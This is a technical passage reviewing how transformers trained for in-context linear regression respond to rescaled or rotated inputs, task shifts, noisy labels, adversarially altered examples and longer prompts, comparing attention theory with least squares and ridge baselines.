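A single model can be enough to distinguish the effect of narrowing the input distribution from the effect of leaving the training subspace. A model trained on a 10-dimensional subspace $A$, as above, can be tested on inputs from a random 5-dimensional subspace of $A$ and on inputs of the same average length from a random 5-dimensional subspace of the complement. Both sets of prompts have five unknowns, linearly dependent inputs and labels of the same variance, and least squares is equally accurate on both. If the model fails on both, it can't handle unusual combinations of inputs. If it fails only on the complement, it fails because training did not cover those directions. A second model, trained on the full space, should be tested on the same prompts as a control, to confirm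 that the architecture can solve them.

If a model's training inputs covered every direction, test inputs can fall outside the training distribution only through their size or position. Each test should change only one of these. To test position, one can shift the mean and then restore the average length. Multiplying all inputs by a constant tests size. Rescaling the examples and the query separately is also useful, because the transformer tolerated a rescaled query better than rescaled examples.

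Interpreting the error requires at least two baselines on the same prompts, least squares and a constant answer of 0. Without the second, a reader can mistake an error worse than that of always answering 0 for a moderate loss of accuracy. The error of 0.30 for inputs at a third of their usual size is one example. The training loss does not determine how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, so a result from one training run may not hold for the next. Results varied most between the runs by Garg and colleagues on rescaled inputs, so using several seeds matters more there than in tests where each input stays familiar.

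## Calculating which shifts break a single layer of linear attention

A single layer of linear attention is simple enough that Zhang and colleagues could work out the exact function it computes after training. With their formula, one can calculate the effect of a shift without running a test. Nobody can write down such a formula for a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million trained weights, so researchers can only sample its behaviour with tests.

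### The solution that training reaches

The layer receives the prompt as a matrix with one column per example and a last column for the query, where a zero stands in for the missing label:

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & \cdots & x_N & x_{\text{query}} \\ y_1 & \cdots & y_N & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Ordinary attention scores how well each pair of columns matches, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax), and takes a weighted average. Zhang and colleagues drop the softmax and use the scores directly. They also merge the four weight matrices of an attention layer into two:

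$$f(E) = E + W^{PV} E \cdot \frac{E^\top W^{KQ} E}{N}.$$

Here $W^{KQ}$ determines the scores and $W^{PV}$ determines what each column contributes. The prediction is the output entry in the position of the zero.

The training inputs come from $N(0, \Lambda)$ and the weight vectors from $N(0, I_d)$, the labels have no noise, and every training prompt has $N$ examples. The analysis assumes unlimited prompts and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss isn't convex, so the training could in principle get stuck, but Zhang and colleagues prove that from a suitable starting point it reaches a global minimum. For a prompt with $k$ examples, the trained layer then predicts

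$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top\, \Gamma^{-1} \Big( \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^k y_i x_i \Big), \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1 + \frac1N\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N} I_d .$$

The term in brackets is the averaging estimator, which is also the result of one gradient step from zero. It tends to $\Lambda w$, and multiplying by $\Gamma^{-1}$ approximately undoes the factor $\Lambda$. The layer therefore performs one preconditioned gradient step, where the preconditioner $\Gamma^{-1}$ is a matrix that rescales the step differently in different directions. Least squares also undoes the spread of the inputs, but it calculates the inverse from the examples in each prompt, while the layer always uses the one stored in its weights during training.

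The terms with $1/N$ come from the randomness of short prompts. Let $S = \frac1N \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, so that the average equals $Sw$. The prediction $x_{\text{query}}^\top A S w$ is most accurate over all training prompts when the fixed matrix $A$ satisfies $A\,\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \mathbb{E}[S]$. For Gaussian inputs, $\mathbb{E}[S] = \Lambda$ and $\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \Gamma\Lambda$, so $A = \Gamma^{-1}$. Because $S$ varies from prompt to prompt, $\mathbb{E}[S^2]$ is larger than $\Lambda^2$, which makes the best $A$ smaller than $\Lambda^{-1}$. This shrinks the prediction towards zero, as ridge regression does, but the strength of the shrinkage depends on the length of the training prompts and doesn't change with the test prompt.

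With 20-dimensional standard Gaussian inputs and $N = 40$, $\Gamma$ is $1.525\, I$, so the layer multiplies the averaging estimate by 0.66. Its normalized error with 40 examples is 0.34, compared with 0.53 for plain averaging and 0.0006 for Garg's transformer. As the test prompt gets longer, the layer's predictions approach 0.66 times the correct label, and its error levels off at 0.12. In general, Zhang and colleagues find that the avoidable part of the error falls as $1/k$ with the length of the test prompt and as $1/N^2$ with the length of the training prompts, so lengthening only one of them can't remove all of it.

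### The response to each shift

Multiplying the weight vector $w$ by a constant multiplies the labels, the average, the prediction and the correct answer by the same constant, so the relative error stays the same. For long prompts, the direction of $w$ doesn't matter either, since the layer recovers any weight vector. Zhang and colleagues extend this to labels that are noisy or nonlinear in $x$. As long as the inputs keep their covariance $\Lambda$, the prediction approaches that of the best linear function for the new labels.

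The query enters the formula only after the examples have produced an estimate of $w$. If this estimate is accurate, the query can come from any distribution, provided it is independent of the examples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layer still predicts well under very general changes to the query, but this requires long training prompts as well as long test prompts. Suppose the 20 input variances add up to 20, one of them is only 0.1, and $N = 40$. In that direction, $\Gamma$ is about 0.60, so the layer recovers only 17% of the weight, however many examples it gets at test time. Ordinary queries have only a small component in this direction, so the missing weight adds little to their error. For a query that lies entirely in this direction, the squared error is 70% of the query's mean squared label.

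Zhang and colleagues point out that the layer predicts 0 when the query is perpendicular to all the examples, as Garg's transformer nearly did. The prediction is guaranteed to be exactly 0 only if $\Gamma$ is a multiple of the identity, as it is for standard Gaussian inputs. With any other covariance, $\Gamma^{-1}$ can change the query's direction, and the prediction is generally not 0.

A change in the distribution of the example inputs is different, because the stored matrix no longer fits the average. If the test inputs have covariance $\Lambda'$ and all prompts are long, then

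$$\hat y \to x_{\text{query}}^\top \Lambda^{-1} \Lambda' w .$$

This equals the correct answer for every query and every $w$ only if $\Lambda' = \Lambda$. Multiplying all inputs by $c$ changes the covariance to $c^2 \Lambda$, so the layer predicts $c^2$ times the correct label, and its squared error is $(c^2 - 1)^2$ times the signal. The last column gives the expected error for standard Gaussian training inputs in 20 dimensions, with 40 examples in training and at test:

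| Inputs multiplied by | Prediction ÷ correct label, long prompts | Squared error ÷ signal, long prompts | Squared error ÷ signal, 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 64 | 42 |

As with plain averaging, the factor $c^2$ comes entirely from the examples, so rescaling them alone distorts the prediction as much as rescaling the whole prompt, and rescaling the query alone doesn't distort it. On small inputs the layer's predictions are too close to 0, so it never does worse than always answering 0, but on large inputs it can overshoot without limit.

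The same thing can happen without any change in the size of the inputs. Suppose two input directions have variances 4 and 1 in training, and these are swapped at test time. The average length of the inputs and the set of variances stay the same, but the layer predicts a quarter of the correct contribution in the first direction and four times the correct contribution in the second. Its error is 7.3 times the signal. Only a layer trained on inputs with equal variance in all directions is safe from rotations like this one.

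Even that layer fails when the inputs come from a subspace. In Garg and colleagues' subspace test, the inputs kept their usual length but occupied 10 dimensions instead of 20, which doubled the variance in each remaining direction. With long prompts, linear attention would therefore predict twice the correct label, and its error would be as large as if it always answered 0. The 12-layer transformer performed almost perfectly on this test.

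### Varying the covariance during training

Training on many covariances does not fix the problem, because the layer still has only one matrix, which fits only one covariance. Zhang and colleagues drew a new diagonal covariance for every training prompt and again proved that training reaches a global minimum. When the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the prompts are long, the optimal matrix multiplies the average by $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]/\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3] = 2/6$, or one third. A direction with variance $\lambda$ then contributes $\lambda/3$ times what it should.

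This is correct only for $\lambda = 3$, a value that fewer than one in 20 of these variances exceed. Averaged over covariances, the prediction is a third of the correct label, and the squared error is a third of the signal. This error occurs on prompts from the training distribution with unlimited examples, so it isn't a failure to generalize. No setting of the layer's weights would do better, because one fixed matrix can't undo many different covariances. If the test variances are 4 or 9 times as large, the squared error grows to about 6 or 43 times the signal.

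Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on GPT-2-type transformers with 20-dimensional inputs, training some on standard Gaussian inputs and others on inputs with random diagonal covariances. The models trained on standard Gaussian inputs handled random covariances at the original scale, which the linear layer can't do even after training on them, but failed when the variances were 4 or 9 times as large. Training on random covariances improved the results at these larger variances, though the models still didn't match least squares at the factor of 9.

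A factor of 4 in variance only doubles the inputs, and Garg's transformer had an error of about 1% of the label variance on doubled inputs. The test here is harsher because it combines the change of scale with a very uneven spread of variances across coordinates. The largest of 20 exponential variances is about 3.6 on average, so at a factor of 4, one coordinate typically has a variance around 14.

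Depth is another possible remedy. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analysed linear attention with $L$ layers that share their weights, which is equivalent to $L$ preconditioned gradient steps. After full training on one fixed covariance with long prompts, the deeper models have the same weakness as the single layer. The paper's formula for a new covariance implies that scaling the inputs by $c$ gives an error of $(1 - c^2)^{2L}$ times the signal, so adding layers helps only if $c$ is below $\sqrt2$. With tripled inputs, each layer multiplies the error by 64, and two layers give an error of 4,096 times the signal. With inputs at a third of their usual size, each layer multiplies the error by 0.79, and twelve layers reduce it to 6% of the signal.

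If training instead rotates the covariance at random from prompt to prompt, no stored matrix can fit all prompts. Bordelon and colleagues show that training then makes the matrix a multiple of the identity, so the model performs plain gradient descent. Depth helps here, even with unlimited examples. For two input directions with variances 4 and 1 in random orientation, the formula gives a lowest possible error of 11% of the signal with one layer, 4.8% with two and 0.7% with four.

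Bordelon and colleagues call the result a general-purpose gradient descent algorithm. That is fair for rotations, since the model treats every orientation alike, but not for scale, because the step size is fixed in training. Training on varied inputs helps only with the kinds of variation those inputs contain. In the four-layer example, scaling the inputs by more than about 1.18 makes the error in the high-variance direction grow with every layer.

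### Task shifts after limited training

Zhang's result that new weight vectors do no harm assumes unlimited training tasks that favour no direction. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, dropped both assumptions. In their model, the inputs have the same isotropic distribution in training and testing. The training weights come from a finite list of vectors drawn from $N(0, C_{\text{train}})$, the test weights come from $N(0, C_{\text{test}})$, and the labels are noisy. They derive the error of a slightly simplified linear attention layer in the limit of large dimension $d$. The prompt length and the number of distinct tasks grow in proportion to $d$, and the number of training prompts grows in proportion to $d^2$.

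The error splits into two parts:

$$\text{error} \simeq e_{\text{scalar}} + \frac1d \operatorname{tr}(C_{\text{test}}\, \mathcal{K}).$$

The matrix $C_{\text{test}}$ affects $e_{\text{scalar}}$ only through the overall size of the test weights. The second part measures the misalignment of the tasks. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ has the same eigenvectors as $C_{\text{train}}$, but its eigenvalues are in the opposite order, so test weights add most error in the directions where training weights were smallest. (Letey and colleagues prove the reversed order for more than $d^2$ training prompts and conjecture it for fewer.)

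A simpler case shows why this happens. With unlimited training, no noise and standard Gaussian inputs, the calculation that produced $\Gamma$ can be repeated for weights with covariance $C$. In a direction where the training weights have variance $\omega$, the layer recovers the share

$$\frac{\omega}{(1 + 1/N)\,\omega + \operatorname{tr}(C)/N}$$

of the true weight, given a long test prompt. If $N = 40$, $\operatorname{tr}(C) = 20$ and $\omega = 0.1$, the share is 17%, the same as in the earlier example with a rare input direction. As $N$ grows, it approaches 100% in every direction, which is the case that Zhang and colleagues describe when they say that the layer easily tolerates task shifts. With short training prompts, shrinking the rarely used directions lowers the training loss, and the cost appears only when test tasks depend on them.

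When training and test tasks are well aligned, the error falls steadily as the number of distinct training tasks grows. When they are poorly aligned, the error can fall and then rise, or rise throughout. Letey and colleagues find that, with few distinct training tasks, concentrating the training weights on fewer directions than the test weights use can work better than training on the test distribution. Too much concentration makes the results worse again, and the advantage fades as the number of tasks increases.

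In a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and 20-dimensional inputs, the misalignment measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the actual error across a range of test distributions. This strongly supports using it to rank test distributions, but a much cruder measure, the trace of $C_{\text{test}} C_{\text{train}}^{-1}$, reached 0.96. All the test covariances also had the same axes as the training covariance, so the experiment didn't include rotated tasks. And a rank correlation doesn't show that the formula gets the size of the error right.

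### A softmax layer trained on a few fixed inputs

Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, keep the softmax but simplify the inputs. Every training input is one of $K$ fixed, mutually perpendicular unit vectors, called features. The labels have no noise and each prompt contains every feature equally often, so the query's exact label is always among the examples. The weight vectors are standard Gaussian. The layer predicts an average of the labels, with softmax weights that depend on the scores $x_i^\top Q\, x_{\text{query}}$.

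Training only needs to raise the score between a feature and itself and lower the scores between different features. The layer then finds the examples that equal the query and copies their label, which is closer to looking something up than to regression. At test time, Deng and colleagues replace the features with $K$ new perpendicular vectors $u_1, \dots, u_K$ of length 1. Their main theorem gives the new scores,

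$$u_j^\top Q\, u_k \;\propto\; u_j^\top V V^\top u_k - \langle u_j, \bar v\rangle \langle u_k, \bar v \rangle,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the training features and $\bar v$ is their sum, scaled to length 1. The error follows directly from these scores. It is small when each new feature scores much higher with itself than with the others.

Under a small shift within the space of the training features, the error stays of the same order as the training error. In two cases, the layer gives every feature the same attention, which Deng and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. In the first, all the new features are perpendicular to the old ones, so every score is 0. In the second, the query equals $\bar v$, even if the new features span the same space as the old ones. With equal attention, the layer predicts the average label, and the formula gives a squared error of $(K-1)/K$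 times the signal. When $K$ is large, this is only slightly better than always answering 0.

For a two-dimensional example of the second case, suppose the training features are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and rotate them by 45° to get $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. The first rotated feature is $\bar v$. When it is the query, the softmax layer averages the two labels and has an error of half the signal. When the other is the query, the layer is exactly as accurate as in training. Least squares would be exact for both queries. Linear attention trained on the same balanced prompts would be too, since the average of $xx^\top$ is $\frac12 I$ before and after the rotation.

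For changes of scale, the pattern reverses, and this softmax layer has trouble with small inputs but not with large ones. Deng and colleagues keep all features at length 1, but multiplying every input by $c$ in their model would multiply every score by $c^2$. For $c = 3$, the layer's attention concentrates even more on the matching examples, and since their labels have the right size, the prediction improves. For $c = 1/3$, the scores shrink by a factor of nine and the attention spreads out.

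Some of the theory's predictions also appear in larger models. Deng and colleagues rotated the inputs of small standard transformers of various depths. Depending on the direction of rotation, the error either rose steadily up to 180° or had two peaks. The theory accounts for the two peaks because a feature's score with itself depends on the square of its overlap with the training features, and reversing the feature doesn't change this square. Deng and colleagues found the same two patterns when they rotated 256 of the 768 internal dimensions of BERT, a language model, on a task of recognizing paraphrases. These results suggest that the theory may apply to larger models, but the evidence is a match between curve shapes, and BERT wasn't doing in-context regression.

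If each new feature overlaps only with its own predecessor, training the layer further on the shifted features can raise or lower its error on the original features. In simulations with two features, one of which stayed the same, the error rose when the other was nearly reversed and fell when its old and new versions were close to perpendicular.

### What carries over to deep softmax models

For a single layer with Gaussian inputs, most of the theory of linear attention also holds for softmax attention. Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, prove that a softmax layer with a very long prompt computes the same function as linear attention, and that training on long enough prompts brings its loss close to the optimum that the linear layer reaches. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) gives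 a similar equivalence in the limit of infinitely many examples. In that limit, a softmax layer with Zhang's solution would also predict nine times the correct label on tripled inputs. Deng's model gives the opposite result because its inputs are a few fixed vectors that the softmax can match exactly.

At ordinary prompt lengths, the equivalence between softmax and linear attention is least reliable for large inputs. Boursier and Boyer's error bound shrinks as a power of the prompt length, and tripling the size of the inputs divides the exponent by nine. Unlike linear attention, the softmax layer outputs a weighted average of the labels times a constant, so its output can't exceed a fixed multiple of the largest label in the prompt. An error of 64 times the signal therefore belongs to linear attention or very long prompts, and one shouldn't expect it from a softmax layer with 40 examples.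 *In-context classification* (2026) studies a different task and reports that its theory of linear attention matched trained softmax attention only in some qualitative respects. It warns that conclusions about the length of test prompts probably depend on the explicit averaging in linear attention.

Like the linear layer, deep transformers are harmed more by rescaled inputs than by rescaled weights or queries. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the failure their formula predicts, but the sizes of the errors don't match the formula. On tripled inputs, the error of Garg's transformer, relative to the label variance, was a thousandth of what the linear layer's would be with long prompts. On inputs scaled to a third of their size, the transformer apparently did worse than it would have by always answering 0, whereas the linear layer can't do worse than that.

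The explanation for the linear layer's failures doesn't apply to the 12-layer transformer either, because that model's results on subspaces and skewed inputs rule out a single stored inverse. The formula is a good reason to test deep models on rescaled inputs, but we can't use it to predict how large their errors will be or where in the network they arise.

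## Testing noisy labels and longer prompts

The standard model trains on exact labels and on prompts of at most 41 pairs. These tests add noise to the labels or lengthen the prompt but draw every input from its usual distribution, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain a failure. Noisy labels do make the comparison with least squares harder to interpret, because least squares is then no longer the best method and performs very badly under some kinds of noise.

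### Gaussian noise and the peak at 20 examples

Garg and colleagues took the model they had trained without noise and added Gaussian noise to the labels in the prompt. The noise had variance 1, compared with 20 for the noiseless labels. The model's error stayed close to that of least squares except near 20 examples. The error also showed double descent, falling as examples were added, rising to a peak where the number of examples equaled the number of unknowns, and then falling again.

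For least squares, the size of this peak follows from a short calculation. If the labels are $y = Xw + \varepsilon$ and there are enough examples, the estimate misses the true weights by

$$\hat w_{\text{LS}} - w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \varepsilon .$$

For noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared length of this vector is $\sigma^2$ times the trace of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$. With standard Gaussian inputs, that matrix has mean $I/(k-d-1)$, so for $k > d+1$ the expected squared error on a new query is

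$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{k-d-1}.$$

The expected error of least squares, divided by $d = 20$, is about 0.05 at 40 examples and 1 at 22. With 22 noisy examples, least squares is therefore no better on average than always answering 0. Between 19 and 21 examples, its expected error is infinite, although averaging over a finite number of prompts gives a finite peak. The error is so large because the example inputs barely differ in some direction, and least squares divides the noise in that direction by a number close to zero.

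Ridge regression avoids this because its penalty limits the division. The table gives the expected normalized error of both methods, with approximate values for ridge regression at its best penalty, $\lambda = 1$.

| Examples | Least squares | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 20 | infinite | 0.21 |
| 22 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
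| 40 | 0.053 | 0.047 |

With noisy labels, a model that imitates least squares does up to several times worse than it could. Garg and colleagues don't consider this a failure, because training without noise doesn't teach a model to apply a regularization penalty. Larger models don't learn to apply one either. In this test, error almost stopped falling at 1.2 million parameters, where it was close to that of least squares.

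With up to 20 examples, some weight vector always fits the noisy labels exactly, so the prompt could have come from a noiseless task with different weights. Fitting the noise is therefore the correct response for a model trained only on exact labels. From 21 examples on, no weight vector fits all the labels, and training contained no prompts like that. A method that solved for the weights from the first 20 examples and ignored the rest would be perfect on noiseless prompts, but its error on noisy prompts would stay at the peak. The model's error comes down again, so it must be combining the extra examples in something like the way least squares does.

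Studies disagree about the peak. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, report that their transformer keeps improving near 20 examples, where least squares makes large errors. Limited precision might explain this, because a network that can't divide accurately by very small numbers can't amplify the noise as much. Their model may also simply be different, as they describe a training set of 10,000 prompts, whereas Garg and colleagues needed about 100,000 distinct prompts for any non-trivial in-context learning. A test at 40 examples can hardly distinguish least squares from ridge regression, since the two differ most between about 18 and 22 examples.

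### Noise of other shapes

Cheng and colleagues tested models trained without label noise on six kinds of it. For each kind, they estimated the highest noise level $\sigma$ at which the transformer does about as well as on exact labels. The thresholds were 0.45 for Gaussian noise, 1.10 for uniform, 0.39 for exponential and 0.43 for Poisson. They were 0.23 for multiplicative noise, which multiplies each label by $1+\varepsilon$, and 0.22 for salt-and-pepper noise, which adds one of two fixed values to a small share of the labels.

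These numbers aren't on a common scale. If the inputs are standard Gaussian and the noise is independent of them, the noise affects the expected error of least squares only through its mean square. The exponential and Poisson noise in this test doesn't average to zero, so its mean square is larger than its variance. (The paper incorrectly calls both kinds symmetric.) In terms of the mean square, the thresholds are fairly close for Gaussian (about 0.20), Poisson (0.22) and exponential noise (0.30), but the threshold for uniform noise is at least 1.1. Least squares would have the same expected error under uniform and Gaussian noise of equal variance. The transformer may respond differently to the two, or the thresholds may be rough. The second explanation is at least as likely, because the paper gives no exact rule for estimating the thresholds.

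The transformer's results under multiplicative noise look worse than they are for a similar reason. The labels have variance 20, so $\sigma = 0.23$ gives the noise a variance of about 1, five times the Gaussian threshold. At $\sigma = 1$, least squares with 40 examples would have an error of roughly 1 as well. But noise alone doesn't explain all of the failure, because Cheng and colleagues also report that under multiplicative and salt-and-pepper noise the transformer did worse than the comparison methods, including least squares, and worse than always answering 0.

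None of the six kinds of noise has infinite variance, so they don't test very heavy tails. Under Cauchy noise, which keeps producing values thousands of times the typical size, least squares has an infinite expected error at any prompt length, so we would learn little from seeing a transformer fail too. A better baseline is the estimator in *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019), which still converges to the true weights under Cauchy noise. If the inputs also have heavy tails, one can use the method in *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2020), which filters the inputs and then applies Huber regression, a variant of least squares that limits the influence of large errors.

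### A few corrupted labels

Cheng and colleagues also tested prompts in which most labels were exact and 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 had added Poisson noise, at magnitudes from 0.1 to 100. The transformer did better than least squares and the other simple methods, and its lead grew as the outliers got larger.

Large label errors make least squares fail. If one of 40 labels is off by $\delta$, the expected normalized error of least squares rises by $\delta^2/760$, so a single label that is off by 28 makes it worse than always answering 0. Under the paper's definition of Poisson noise, magnitude 10 produces outliers of around 100, and one of these raises the error to 13. At magnitude 100, the outliers are around 10,000 and the error exceeds 100,000. At magnitude 1 or below, a single outlier has almost no effect.

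So the transformer isn't running least squares on these prompts, but it isn't necessarily detecting and discarding outliers. Any method with bounded predictions beats least squares when the outliers are large enough, even one that always predicts 0. GPT-2-type networks normalize the size of their internal activations at every layer, and this alone may keep one enormous label from producing an enormous prediction. Robustness would require the model's error to stay close to that of least squares fitted only to the clean examples. The poor result with salt-and-pepper noise, which also corrupts only a few labels, is a reason to doubt that it would.

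### Examples chosen by an adversary

Random corruption may miss a model's weak points. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, searched for them directly. They picked a few examples in a 40-example prompt and used gradient descent to adjust them, bringing the model's prediction for the query as close as possible to a wrong value chosen in advance. The adjustments could be any size, so this isn't a test of tiny perturbations.

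Changing the input of a single example was enough to steer an 8-layer transformer's prediction to the chosen value, while steering it by changing labels usually required changing several. Deeper models weren't consistently harder to steer. Changing a fixed number of examples did less damage to models trained on longer prompts, but changing a fixed share of the examples did about as much damage as it did to models trained on shorter ones.

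Least squares has the same weakness. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, so changing any one label with a nonzero weight can move the prediction to any target. With 40 examples, the typical weight is about 0.16, so moving the prediction by 1 takes a change of roughly 6 in the label. Anwar and colleagues give a formula for doing the same to a single layer of linear attention. Yet when they ran their gradient search on least squares, changing a single label was also much less successful than changing a single input. The search evidently misses some label changes that would work, so its low success with the transformer's labels is weak evidence that the transformer resists such changes.

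A more informative test is whether a prompt that fools one predictor also fools another. If the transformer computed least squares, attacks designed against either would work on both. Anwar and colleagues found that inputs altered to fool least squares led some transformers, but not all, to predictions similar to those of least squares. Inputs altered to fool a transformer mostly made its predictions differ greatly from those of least squares, so the transformer seems to have weaknesses that least squares lacks. Attacks calculated for linear attention made the larger models' predictions worse but did not move them to the target.

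Attacks also failed to carry over between transformers that differed only in their random seed, although they transferred well between models with 3 or 6 layers and progressively worse between deeper ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all these models learn one textbook algorithm. But an attack targets the prompts on which a model's approximation is worst, and two approximations of the same algorithm can have their largest errors on different prompts. Anwar and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models learn different algorithms or different implementations of one algorithm.

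Including attacks in training made the models much less vulnerable, and models trained against 3 changed examples also became more resistant to 7. Training against changed inputs reduced accuracy on clean prompts slightly, and training against changed labels reduced it somewhat more. So the architecture can represent a more robust method, but ordinary training doesn't require the model to learn one. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) extends this work to classification.

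### Prompts longer than those in training

Once the number of examples is well past the number of unknowns, least squares stays exact as more are added if the labels have no noise, and its error keeps falling if they do. A transformer whose error rises when the prompt is longer than the training length therefore fails in a way that least squares doesn't.

Position encoding is a likely cause of errors on longer prompts. Attention alone doesn't account for the order of its inputs, so GPT-2 adds a separate trained vector at each position. In the model of Garg and colleagues, the $i$-th input is at position $2i-1$ and its label follows. When training prompts have 41 pairs, nothing beyond position 81 affects the training loss, so the vectors for later positions keep their random starting values. In a longer prompt, the model adds these untrained vectors to otherwise ordinary examples.

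Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning*, compared such a transformer with a DeepSet, the permutation-invariant (order-independent) network from the earlier tests with shifted means. It predicts

$$\hat y = \psi\Big(\rho\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \phi(x_i, y_i)\Big),\; x_{\text{query}}\Big),$$

where $\phi$, $\rho$ and $\psi$ are ordinary small networks. The inputs had 10 dimensions, and training prompts had up to 50 examples. Within that range both networks did about as well as least squares. At 100 examples the transformer had become slightly worse, while the DeepSet still matched least squares. With label noise of variance 1, which neither network had trained on, the DeepSet was again stable at every length.

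A third network, a transformer with the same position vector at every position, did better than the DeepSet at all lengths and stayed competitive with least squares and ridge regression under noise. Chen and colleagues conclude that permutation invariance is crucial under distribution shift. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves that the Bayes predictor, which is optimal, also ignores the order of the examples as long as they are independent draws given the task.

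But the experiment doesn't establish that invariance helps with longer prompts. The DeepSet also averages over the examples, and an average over 100 of them is close to an average over 50. If it summed them instead, it would be just as invariant, but doubling the prompt would double the input to $\rho$. The modified transformer also isn't fully invariant, since each position still attends only to earlier ones. It needs some information about order to match each label with its input. And the DeepSet can be stable without being accurate, since it again did worse than the ordinary transformer when the mean of the inputs moved to 2.

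In *DeepOSets*, Chiu, Hong and Braga-Neto (2024) found a similar advantage under noise with a related permutation-invariant network. They trained it on exact labels and tested it with noise variances from 0.25 to 2. With one-dimensional inputs, it was more accurate than the transformer at every noise level and prompt length they tried. One-dimensional inputs are an easy case, but the result shows that two networks trained on exact labels can respond differently to noisy ones.

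Later tests suggest that position encoding isn't the whole explanation. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, trained 13 architectures on linear regression with up to 31 examples. The transformers matched ridge regression at 31 examples but quickly got worse on longer prompts. This included a Llama 2-type model, which has no untrained position vectors. It uses rotary encoding, which rotates internal vectors by an angle that depends on position, so that attention depends on the distance between positions. The encoding is defined for all distances, although long prompts contain some that weren't in training. Removing position encodings helped, but the error still grew with length. The pattern was much the same with and without Gaussian noise in the labels, so noise isn't the cause.

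Two recent papers on other tasks suggest different reasons for failure on longer prompts. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) treats unseen position numbers as the problem. It draws position numbers from the same continuous range in training and testing, so longer prompts stay within that range. *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs* (2025) trained models to output the length of a sequence, and their loss rose sharply beyond the training length of 10 with every position encoding tried. In that task, the correct answers for longer sequences fall outside the range seen in training. Labels in linear regression don't grow with prompt length, so this explanation can't apply directly to the model's output. It could apply to quantities inside the network, such as a running sum over examples or attention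 spread over more of them, but these experiments didn't measure those.

### Telling a length failure from a noise failure

The two failures occur in different places. The noise peak is at the number of unknowns, $k = d$, and moves when $d$ changes. A length failure begins at or beyond the longest training prompt and moves when that length changes. The training length should therefore be well above $d$, as it is in the standard model. Four tests on that model then keep noise and length apart:

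| Test prompt | Expected error of least squares | What a much larger error indicates |
|---|---|---|
| 40 examples, exact labels | 0 | Inaccuracy without any shift (0.0006 is normal) |
| 40 examples, noise of variance 1 | 0.053 | A noise failure |
| 80 examples, exact labels | 0 | A length failure |
| 80 examples, noise of variance 1 | 0.017 | Either failure, or an interaction if the model passes the two tests above |

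These values measure error against the query's noiseless label. Scoring against a noisy label would add 0.05 to every method's error. That is three times the error of least squares at 80 examples, and could easily hide that a model has stopped improving.

If the model fails with 80 noiseless examples, the next step is to test whether the positions or the number of examples caused the failure. With GPT-2's encoding, one can give an ordinary 40-example prompt position numbers beyond the trained range. If the model fails on that prompt, the untrained position vectors are enough to cause failure. Under rotary encoding, shifting all positions by the same amount has no effect, so one has to widen the gaps between them. If a model without any position encoding still fails at 80 examples, the failure must have another cause.

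## Testing tasks outside the training range

In the tests of noise and prompt length, the hidden weight vector came from the same distribution as in training. The standard model is hard to test on unfamiliar tasks, because its training weight vectors point in every direction and each prompt uses a new one. Researchers therefore restrict the training tasks, either to a short list of weight vectors scattered over the whole task space or to an unlimited supply from only part of it. They use "task diversity" for both the number of training tasks and how much of the space those tasks cover, but a model can be trained with enough of one and too little of the other.

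### How many tasks training needs

Garg and colleagues found that training on only 1,000 weight vectors was enough for some in-context learning, and their model trained on 10,000 was too accurate to be looking up a single stored vector. That model could still have been averaging several stored vectors, as the Bayes predictor for a finite list does, because an average can be closer to the true $w$ than any vector in the list.

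Raventós and colleagues compared their transformers with that predictor. Each problem had 8 dimensions, a prompt of 16 pairs and label noise of variance 0.25. They drew a list of $M$ weight vectors from a standard Gaussian, trained an 8-layer transformer on 128 million prompts using only those vectors, and then tested it on new Gaussian vectors. Ridge regression is the best possible method for the new vectors, and the Bayes predictor is the best for the listed ones.

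When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the Bayes predictor, so it was very accurate on the training tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, it approached ridge regression much faster than the Bayes predictor did. At 32,768 tasks, it was about as accurate as ridge regression on new tasks, while the Bayes predictor for the same training tasks was still clearly worse. The researchers also tested weight vectors on paths between those of two training tasks. At the halfway point, a model trained on 32 tasks did as badly as the Bayes predictor, one trained on 1,024 did better than the Bayes predictor but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

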